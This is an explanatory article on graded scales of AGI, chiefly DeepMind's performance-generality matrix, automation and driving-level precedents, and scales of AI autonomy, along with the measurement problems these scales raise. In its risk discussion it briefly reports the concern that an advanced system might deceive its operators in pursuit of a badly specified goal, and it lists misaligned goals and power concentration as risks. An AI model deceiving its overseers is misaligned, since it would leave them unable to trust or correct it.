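# Levels of AGI: graded scales of general AI capability and their use in forecasting and policy

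## What a level of AGI measures, and the automation scales it was modelled on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on which tasks and which people, and for years they argued over where to draw a single line between systems that are AGI and systems that are not. Since 2023, several research groups and companies have instead proposed scales of ordered levels. A system reaches a level by meeting the conditions the scale's designers set for it. One of the first proposals, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, modelled its levels on the car industry's levels of driving automation. Neither those driving levels nor the engineering scales that preceded them measure intelligence.

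### The term and its definitions

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories would set off an arms race, and he thought advanced AI could do the same by running mines, factories and armies without people. He used the term for "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over essentially any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. His criterion was whether these systems could replace people, and he did not require them to be conscious or to copy the brain.

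His phrase did not catch on. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions and adopted Legg's, "artificial general intelligence". The book's description of AGI was quite different from Gubrud's and did not involve replacing workers. It described systems that had a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control and could learn to solve problems that nobody had in mind when building them.

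Later contracts and public claims rely on a third definition. In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, published a Charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone and did not redefine the term, although a commercial agreement with Microsoft had relied on it for years.

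The Charter's wording is ambiguous. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker or the best one. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the number of jobs, or the share of wages. "Work" may or may not include physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing; Morris and colleagues guess that it does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. "Highly autonomous" adds a condition unrelated to skill. A system that matched people at every intellectual task but acted only with a person's approval would fit the everyday meaning of AGI but arguably not the Charter's.

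Journalists confused different meanings of AGI almost at once. On 10 April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* quoted the Charter's definition, and in the next sentence described it as a wish to make machines "smarter than people". These are separate claims, because a machine could do most paid work better than the people who now do it without being smarter than them in any wider sense.

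### Performance, generality and autonomy

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from using one term for three properties. The chess program Stockfish shows the difference between two of them, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and Stockfish is at the top of that scale because it plays chess better than any human. But it does nothing else, so its generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance, is close to nil.

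A general-purpose chatbot is far more general than the chess engine Stockfish. It can draft a letter of complaint, explain a tax form, repair a spreadsheet and play some chess, although it loses to Stockfish every time and perhaps does none of these things better than a competent clerk.

If the user gives that assistant access to an email account and a bank account, asks it to organise a house move, and goes on holiday, the assistant's autonomy increases while its skills stay the same. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. A clumsy sentence in a draft letter, which the user used to fix in a minute, now goes straight to the landlord.

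Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes new ways of working with a system possible but does not determine which one people choose. A firm may closely supervise a very capable model or let a poor one deal with customers unsupervised, so a capability score alone is a weak guide to risk.

Performance and generality are harder to separate than the chess example suggests. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do at a *given* level of performance, so it depends on the level chosen. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, and so "We got AGI when we started to have language". If the required level is very low, he is right. Morris and colleagues set a higher level, and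 object that a model which can attempt mathematics or write code, but not reliably get it right, is not yet general in a useful sense. The two sides agree fairly well about what the early models could do, but disagree about how well a system has to do a task before it counts.

Goertzel writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but that some systems are more general than others. At a 2010 conference, he presented a formal definition that separated a system's generality from its degree of intelligence. If both come in degrees, a scale is the natural way to report them.

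### What the numbers on a scale mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which operations on their numbers are valid. Numbers on a nominal scale are only names, like those on football shirts. Numbers on an ordinal scale give an order but not the distance between steps. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

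The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a familiar example of an ordinal scale. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, because each scratches the one before it. The two steps look equal only because Friedrich Mohs numbered his minerals in sequence. Laboratory instruments put corundum at roughly twice the hardness of topaz, and diamond at several times that of corundum.

A scale is ordinal if one can replace its numbers with any others that rise in the same order without losing information. Suppose we relabel five levels from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50. Every statement about which system ranks above which remains true, but the third level moves from halfway between the second and fourth to eight-ninths of the way up, since (10 − 2) / (11 − 2) = 8/9. So "halfway from level 2 to level 4" describes the labels rather than the systems, and an average of several levels has the same defect.

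If AI systems take two years to get from level 1 to level 2, the scale gives no reason to expect level 3 in another two years, because its steps are not defined to be the same size. To estimate a date, a forecaster needs some other quantity that has a unit.

### Ten levels of automation, then four functions

Engineers had been grading automation for decades before anyone graded AGI. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) about vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from the surface. Signals through water are slow, so an operator cannot correct every movement, and a designer must decide how much to leave to the computer on board. Sheridan and Verplank laid out the possibilities in ten levels, which later authors usually give in this form:

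1. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
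10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The steps between levels differ in kind as well as in size, so they have no common unit. Between levels 3 and 4, the list of options gets shorter. Between levels 5 and 6, an operator's failure to respond goes from preventing the action to allowing it. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts alone, and only its reporting to the operator varies.

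Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, but a machine can also take over the work that comes before a choice, so the three researchers graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. A car's satellite navigation unit shows why a single number is not enough. It gathers position and traffic data and works out journey times without the driver's help. It then recommends a route, which the driver may ignore, and it does not steer. Its automation is high on the first two functions, middling on the third and absent on the fourth.

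The 2000 paper also advised designers on choosing a level. They should first ask how a given degree of automation affects a person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and what the consequences of its mistakes would be. On this view, the right level is often well below the highest one available. Morris and colleagues describe these earlier taxonomies as "computer-centric", concerned with how much control a designer gives up to the machine, but they likewise say that people may prefer low autonomy for a task even when they have a system capable of more.

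### Six levels of driving

DeepMind's researchers explicitly modelled their scale on one from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) revises a document from 2014. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events on it, and excludes choosing a destination. The levels differ in how these tasks are divided between the driver and the automated system.

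| Level | The system, while engaged | The person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives | No set limits |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Limited |
| 2, Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds, supervises | Limited |
| 3, Conditional | Does all the driving | Stays ready to take over on request | Limited |
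| 4, High | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, for instance by pulling over | Rides as a passenger | Limited |
| 5, Full | As at level 4 | Rides as a passenger | Anywhere a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

The last column covers the conditions in which a feature works, which may include road type, speed, weather and a mapped area. An accurate description of a feature has to give these conditions along with its level. SAE International acknowledges that the division of labour and the conditions are separate axes, which it combines into one set of levels for simplicity.

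Because of this simplification, a higher level of driving automation does not necessarily mean better technology. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on fixed, walled-off courses, are level 4, but a level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is far harder to build. A single car can also have features at several levels, such as cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automatic valet parking at level 4. Its level at any moment is that of the feature the driver has switched on.

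A level does not measure safety or quality. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a driving automation feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. A level 5 feature remains level 5 even when it encounters a road it cannot handle. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel at level 3 still has the role of standing by to take over, even though they are performing it badly. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote human to take over in an emergency is level 3, but this does not imply that it is unsafe.

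SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal" to keep people from reading the numbers as a ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The phrase seems a little too strong, since the system's share of the driving grows from level 0 to level 5.

The industry has read them that way anyway, describing some driver-assistance products as "Level 2-Plus", as if an especially good level 2 system were partway to level 3. In an interview about the 2021 revision, SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), quoted a defender of the standard saying that no such level exists: "There are no in-betweens!" The standard itself forbids fractions such as 2.5 or 4.7. This matters because the boundary between levels 2 and 3 determines who has to watch the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says,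 "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A driver who mistakes "Plus" for permission to pay a bit less attention could cause a fatal crash.

### One line or several steps

Morris and colleagues say the SAE levels made it possible to discuss "policy and progress" in autonomous vehicles clearly, and they want the same for AGI. The case for graded levels is strongest where a single threshold is least informative. Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model is not AGI under the OpenAI Charter. The model could be mediocre at most work, superb at 40 per cent of work and useless at the rest, or better than people at nearly everything but owned by someone who insists on approving each action. A regulator or an employer would want to respond differently in each case, but couldn't tell from the announcement which one they faced.

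A single scale also leaves out the order in which a system gains abilities. Morris and colleagues treat that order as a safety question in itself, because a system that gained strong chemical engineering skills before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous. Gubrud already expected in 1997 that AI would develop through "varied and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence.

Graded levels are meant to record such differences. They also put rival definitions of AGI at different points on one scale, so that people who think the chatbots of 2023 were AGI and people who are waiting for machines to outperform most workers can at least agree on a particular system's level.

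But "progress" is close to the one reading that SAE International warns against, and a level of AGI is harder to establish than a level of driving automation. A car maker can set a feature's level by deciding who must watch the road, but showing that a system outperforms half of all skilled adults at most cognitive tasks requires a list of tasks, a sample of people to compare it with, and some agreement about how many failures to allow. Morris and colleagues intend each level to have its own benchmarks, but they published the levels without any.

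## DeepMind's 2023 matrix of performance and generality

Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted their levels of AGI proposal online in November 2023. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report experiments, and revised it again in September 2025. Its main table sorts AI systems by performance and generality, and a separate scale covers autonomy.

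### From nine definitions to six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing accounts of AGI, or something close to it, and looked for what was worth keeping in each and what problems would arise in applying it.

Three of the nine definitions concern thinking, minds or brains. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and has to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could settle. The DeepMind researchers approve of that aim but reject the test, because in practice it mostly shows how easy people are to fool, and language models already pass some versions of it. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Scientists do not agree on how to detect consciousness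 in a machine, so nobody could apply this definition. Gubrud's 1997 definition requires systems to rival the brain in complexity and speed, but the neural networks behind modern chatbots succeeded without learning the way people do, so a close likeness to the brain seems unnecessary.

The first principle in "Levels of AGI" is to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes. A system could therefore qualify without thinking like a person, understanding anything or having feelings.

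The second principle in "Levels of AGI" is that a definition of AGI needs both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs, set no minimum standard of performance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included both, defining AGI as an intelligence that is "flexible and general" and about as resourceful and reliable as a human's.

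Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which leaves out physical work. In a 2015 book, Murray Shanahan added that it should be able to *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Morris and colleagues adopt both ideas in their third principle. They do not require a body, partly because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, though they concede that a system may need one to learn certain things about the world. The principle also calls for what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help, without which a system could do only the tasks its developers had prepared it for.

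The fourth principle, to judge potential and not deployment, follows from the paper's criticism of the OpenAI Charter. "Levels of AGI" praises the Charter's focus on economic value as measurable, but objects that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and that a system earns nothing until somebody uses it. If a law kept a very able AI doctor out of hospitals, its economic value would be zero regardless of its medical skill. The principle therefore requires only that a system demonstrate a capability, whether or not it is deployed.

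Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The DeepMind researchers find this too narrow, and they worry about a system whose only target is profit. But the task is long and has many real-world steps, unlike most AI benchmarks. This fits their fifth principle, that tests should resemble things people value outside the laboratory, even if that makes them harder to score. Psychologists call this quality ecological validity.

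Marcus had also suggested five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The DeepMind researchers welcome a definition that includes tests. They write that failing some of these might show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is one.

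The sixth principle is to define stages on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. "Levels of AGI" places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's rival definition at level 1, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at level 2, and the OpenAI Charter's at level 4. The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" is ambiguous, and the level 4 placement is based on reading it as outperforming nearly all skilled workers. If it means outperforming the average worker, the Charter's definition belongs at level 2.

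The decision to ignore processes is probably the most contested of the six. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill and not intelligence, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, denying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that general intelligence exists at all, "artificial or natural". Her objection applies more to the name than to the levels, since an employer who wants to know whether a system can do the accounts does not need a theory of intelligence. Chollet's objection is harder to dismiss, because a system that has memorised its way to a good score may fail when the work changes. Morris and colleagues partly address it by including the learning of new skills among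 their required abilities, but they do not specify how to test for it.

### The matrix

The table below lists the levels and some of the example systems. Morris and colleagues call the examples approximations because a firm rating would need a standard set of tests. A narrow system does a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

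| Level | Condition | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, a compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (all as of 2023) |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive comments | Not yet achieved |
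| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

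To earn a rating, a general system has to meet that rating's performance threshold on *most* cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI could be Superhuman at chess and Expert at proofreading if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of the rest.

The paper called level 4 "Virtuoso" until the September 2025 revision, which renamed it "Exceptional". A footnote in the revision cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) for the new name. The condition for the level is the same, so no system's rating changes, but readers will see both names. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the levels with "Virtuoso", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to grade AI systems, uses "Exceptional".

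Level 0 does not really belong in the sequence. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, so on performance alone it would be at level 5. It is at level 0 because it isn't AI, but that is a judgement about how the device works, which the first principle excludes. The general example at level 0, Mechanical Turk, fits even less well, because its intelligence belongs to the people doing the jobs. This matters little in practice, since a calculator is not a serious candidate for AGI, but the performance scale proper begins at level 1.

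AlphaFold is at level 5, the highest level, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Deep Blue is only at level 4, although it beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. "Levels of AGI" does not explain the difference. Deep Blue's narrow margin may be the reason, since it won the match by one point and lost one of the six games.

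"Levels of AGI" also says that an ASI might do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Human percentiles are meaningless for such tasks. For example, if no person can understand sperm whales, a program that correctly interpreted one click in fifty would outperform 100% of humans while still being a bad interpreter.

The steps between levels are also uneven. If ability at some task follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median and the 99th about 2.3. Level 5 has no fixed place on the curve because it depends on how good the best person is. For a skill that millions of people practise, the champion may be far beyond the 99th percentile. But if only a hundred people practise it, a system that outperforms 99 of them is Exceptional and needs to outperform just one more to be Superhuman. Morris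 and colleagues warn that progress between levels may not be steady, and they suspect that a system that had learned how to learn would move up faster.

"Levels of AGI" also proposes that each level have its own list of risks, but it only sketches them. It predicts that most harm from systems below Expert level will come from people misusing them. An Expert AGI would fail at fewer tasks but could displace workers in one industry after another. From level 4 upwards, the paper's concern is that a system able to outperform its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A regulator who tied rules to these lists would need to know a system's level fairly exactly.

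### The rating of the 2023 chatbots

In September 2023 the researchers rated the leading language models, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that required factual accuracy. Morris (2024) added in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the chatbots were Expert at some narrow tasks. The ratings were estimates by people who knew the systems well, not test results, and the makers have long since replaced these models.

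Later writers have sometimes misreported the matrix. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, for example, says that the DeepMind researchers rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. The mistake is easy to make because language models appear in the matrix twice. They are in the general column at level 1 as whole systems, and in the narrow column at level 2 for the subset of tasks they did well.

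Morris and colleagues recommended that the documentation for a new model list its performance levels on different tasks, so that a user could see, for example, that it was Competent at writing essays but only Emerging at arithmetic. For most purposes that list would be more useful than the overall rating, because someone who wants help with a tax return needs to know how well the model does that kind of work.

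### How many tasks are "most"?

*Levels of AGI* acknowledges that the generality half of its matrix is unfinished. It does not specify which tasks to include, whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, or what proportion of them a system must master. Changing the required proportion alone can move a system by two levels.

Suppose the list has ten tasks, and a system scores at the 99th, 95th, 92nd, 91st, 90th, 80th, 70th, 60th, 40th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults. It reaches the Expert standard (90th percentile) on five tasks and the Competent standard (50th percentile) on eight. Suppose also that even its 20th-percentile work is at least as good as an unskilled person's, so it reaches the Emerging standard on all ten.

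| If "most" means | Tasks needed | Expert on 5 | Competent on 8 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 5 | Enough | Enough | Expert |
| More than half | 6 | Too few | Enough | Competent |
| At least 90% | 9 | Too few | Too few | Emerging |

Ranking the scores from best to worst and counting down to the number of tasks each rule requires is a quick way to get the same answers. The fifth score is 90, the sixth is 80 and the ninth is 40, and each sets the rating under its rule. Under each rule, the other nine scores matter only for their place in the order. Under the strictest rule, the system would still be Emerging if its best eight scores all rose to the 99th percentile, or if its worst score fell from the 20th percentile to the 5th, as long as that was no worse than an unskilled person.

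Here, the difference between "at least half" and "more than half" separates a system that would match many people's idea of AGI from one that the designers expect to disrupt whole industries. The most demanding rule seems closest to what they have in mind. Their definition of the levels refers to "most" tasks and their section on testing to a "majority", but they write in a footnote that the share will probably be "a very high percentage", though not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything. They mention 90% as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set. A system that reached the Competent level on only 51% of tasks would meet the definition's wording but fall well short of the share described in the footnote.

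The choice of tasks can affect the same system's rating as much as the required share can. Suppose the 91st-percentile task was translation, and the testers split it into translating into English and translating out of it, with the system at the 91st percentile on both. The system now meets the Expert standard on six of eleven tasks, so under the "more than half" rule it rises from Competent to Expert. If the testers instead leave translation as one task and add another that the system does badly, it meets the standard on five of eleven, and under the "at least half" rule it drops from Expert to Competent.

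Morris and colleagues knew that whoever wrote the list would have a great deal of influence. Partly for that reason, they did not write it themselves, and thought the job needed people from many organisations and disciplines. They wanted a test that covered language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the learning of new skills, with some open-ended tasks scored by human judges. They leaned towards including dangerous abilities such as deception, tested in a sealed-off setting, but acknowledged that publishing such tests could help someone train a model to do well on them. DeepMind did not follow up with a measurement protocol until 2026.

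### Why a level is easier to deny than to prove

Nobody can list everything that a general intelligence should be able to do, so Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. They cannot prove that a system has reached a level, but they may assume it has "for practical purposes" if it passes most of the benchmark, including recently added tasks. The system may still fail some task that nobody has tried, but Morris and colleagues argue that after enough testing the remaining failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter.

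Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the paper within days in issue 348 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, calling its definition of AGI "actually falsifiable and useful" (Clark, 2023). No finite number of successes can prove that a system meets the definition, although a finite number of failures can disprove it.

Nobody can draw a random sample from "all cognitive tasks", so a system's 95% pass rate on a benchmark applies only to that benchmark, and how far it carries over to other work is a matter of judgement. A random sample would usually support a good estimate for the whole, as when a factory tests a few hundred randomly chosen light bulbs to estimate the fault rate of a batch.

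The lopsided testing rule may not fit the definition. If a Competent AGI needs to reach the median on most tasks, a few failures do not refute the claim, however ordinary the failed tasks are. The system in the example above falls below the median skilled adult on two tasks of ten. It is Competent by the "more than half" rule, but the testing rule might deny it that level. The two rules agree only if the required share is so high that a handful of failures disqualifies a system, or if certain basic tasks are compulsory. "Levels of AGI" leaves both points open, and its testing rule refers to "tasks" in the plural, so it seems wrong to say that one embarrassing mistake, such as a miscounted letter or a failed sum, shows that a system is not an AGI at some level.

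Testers also have to sample the people they compare the system with. If 3% of all skilled adults are better than the system, it belongs at the 97th percentile, one level below Exceptional. But if testers recruit 100 skilled adults, there is about a 19% chance that at most one of them beats the system, which would put it at the 99th percentile. The chance that none of them does is about 5%, and the testers might then be tempted to call it Superhuman. Separating levels 3, 4 and 5 takes many more than 100 skilled people per task, and their time is expensive. Establishing that a system outperforms 100% of humans would require testing everyone.

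Who does the testing also matters for a public claim. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) assessed several definitions of AGI as standards for settling disputes and found that DeepMind's levels had no test that outsiders could run and no outside body to certify results. He compares a definition from an organisation that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but is not independent. Two chatbots in the matrix, Bard and Gemini, were Google's own. DeepMind rated them no higher than ChatGPT, so the table shows no sign of favouritism. But Google would have gained a great deal from a level 2 rating, and nothing in the paper would have prevented DeepMind from awarding one.

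### Skilled compared with whom?

The comparison group is unskilled humans at level 1, adults with the relevant skill at levels 2 to 4, and all humans at level 5. A system can fall between the definitions of levels 1 and 2. Software that read scans as well as a radiologist at the 40th percentile would be far more than "somewhat better" than an unskilled person, who cannot read a scan at all, but it would not be Competent. In practice it would have to count as Emerging, alongside software that was barely better than guessing.

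Morris and colleagues compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. In their example of writing in English, the comparison group would be people who are literate and fluent in English. Otherwise any program that produced a passable English sentence would outperform everyone who does not know the language.

The price is that the same level means very different things for different tasks. Let *f* be the fraction of all adults who have a skill, and *q* the fraction of those skilled adults whom a system outperforms. If it also outperforms everyone without the skill, then it outperforms this fraction of all adults:

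(1 − *f*) + *f* × *q*

If 90% of adults can read a newspaper, a system that reads as well as the median reader outperforms 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 55% of all adults. If 1% can read Latin, a system that reads it as well as the median Latinist outperforms 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 99.5% of all adults. Both systems are at the matrix's Competent level. A system that outperformed only 10% of Latinists would outperform 99.1% of all adults but would still be at the Emerging level for Latin.

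I don't think this makes the approach unworkable, but the designers have to say who counts as skilled each time, and they are not always strict about it.

 

"Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people" could draw, but most people cannot draw. The rule for Expert seems to require a comparison with professional illustrators. DALL-E 2 would need to outperform nine in ten of them, and it often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

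Choosing a separate skilled group for each task also means that no person would score very well. An experienced accountant may be above the median at bookkeeping and letter-writing, but she is not also a skilled translator, radiologist, programmer and contract lawyer. On a list of a hundred professional tasks, she might reach the practitioners' median on five. She would be at level 1 at best, although she is as generally intelligent as anyone else. Yet the paper opens by describing AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", which sounds like a system as capable as she is. A Competent AGI on the professional list would be closer to a large group of ordinary specialists from different fields.

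If the list instead consists of everyday tasks, such as following a story, planning a trip or explaining a bill, nearly all adults have the relevant skills, and the accountant is near the median on most of the tasks. A Competent AGI then resembles one ordinary person. So two people could both expect "Competent AGI" by the same date and have very different machines in mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) avoids this problem by using a single reference person, a "well-educated adult", for every ability.

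Morris and colleagues suggest that whether the humans in the comparison may use tools depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This seems right for cars, but if human programmers may use AI assistants, their performance will improve whenever the assistants do, and a model could drop from Expert to Competent without getting any worse.

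### Narrow, general and the space between

The matrix has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. A system that could do all the work of a law firm but nothing else would count as narrow, like a chess program, because it covers a "clearly scoped" set of tasks. If its developers added accounting, medicine and teaching, it would at some point become general, but the matrix doesn't specify where that point is.

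According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the matrix in 2025 for treating generality as binary and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* makes a smaller change to the matrix, adding an "intermediate state" between Competent narrow AI and Competent AGI.

*Levels of AGI* offers a partial answer by defining generality as a *range* of tasks, which can be wider or narrower by any amount. Its discussion of testing also refers to "a given level of generality". The paper therefore treats generality as a matter of degree, although its table has only two categories. More columns would let an observer record that the legal AI system had learned medicine. But each new boundary would bring its own dispute about which tasks count and how many are needed, and the paper does not settle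 that question for the one boundary it already has.

### What a system can do and what its users get

Under the principle of judging potential, a system's level depends on what it can do under good conditions. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert, but add that it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write the elaborate prompts that produce its best pictures. They cite studies of users who struggled to write prompts, and a website where skilled prompt writers sold prompts to less skilled users.

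A safety inspector should use the higher rating, since a malicious user may be an expert or may hire one. An employer who plans to give the tool to ordinary staff should use the lower rating. "Levels of AGI" draws a different conclusion from the same case, that benchmarks need to measure "deployed rather than idealized performance", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own principle.

The two can be reconciled if "deployment" has two meanings. One is whether a system is on sale and in use, which depends on laws and business decisions, and the designers are right to keep that out of a definition. The other is whether the people in the test are like the people who will use the system. A laboratory can arrange that without releasing the system, by having ordinary users try it and scoring what they produce. DALL-E 2 would then have two ratings, Expert when used by a specialist and Competent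 when used by anyone else, and a published level would have to come with a note of who used the system in the test.

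## Scales of autonomy for AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy a separate scale to record how the use of a system can change its risks without changing the quality of its output. For example, a firm could connect DALL-E 2 to a program that writes the prompts and publishes the pictures before anyone has looked at them. The pictures would be no better or worse, but an embarrassing one would be much more likely to reach the public.

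### DeepMind's six levels of autonomy

DeepMind's autonomy scale grades the working arrangement between a system and the people who use it.

| Level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely | Risks it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | None | None beyond existing ones |
| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
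| 2, Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | A person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating software as a person, rapid social change |
| 4, Expert | AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
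| 5, Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misaligned goals, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues classify a grammar checker as a tool and a language model that summarises documents on request as a consultant. They classify a chess program as a collaborator when a player trains by playing and analysing games with it. Their example for level 5 is an autonomous personal assistant, which they mark as "not yet unlocked".

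*Levels of AGI* describes a level of autonomy as "unlocked" when a system is capable enough for people to deploy it successfully in that way and want to. A narrow system usually needs a higher performance rating than a general one to unlock the same level of autonomy, because a general system may perform well above its overall rating at the tasks people bring to it. For instance, people are likely to consult a narrow system once it is rated Expert, but a general system once it is rated Emerging.

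The third column contains predictions, for which the paper gives no data, and it can't stop a firm from giving a system more autonomy than the system can handle. The definition of level 5 assumes that the agent acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. An unreliable agent that a firm leaves running all weekend is therefore arguably not at level 5, although nobody is supervising it. A regulator who used the scale to find unsupervised systems could miss the most dangerous ones.

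Morris and colleagues note that people may choose less autonomy than a system could handle. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people might choose manual driving to teach a learner, enjoy the drive, test someone for a licence, or cope with weather in which the sensors don't work. They also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. For example, a camera that sets its own focus and exposure still lets the photographer override both.

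### Grading the user's role

K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), make the designer's choice the basis of their scale. They treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision that is separate from its capability and from the environment in which it works. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
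2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over a task.
3. As a consultant, the user answers questions about preferences or expertise while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user gives or refuses consent when the agent reaches a risky step or one that the user has marked in advance.
5. As an observer, the user watches and can switch the agent off.

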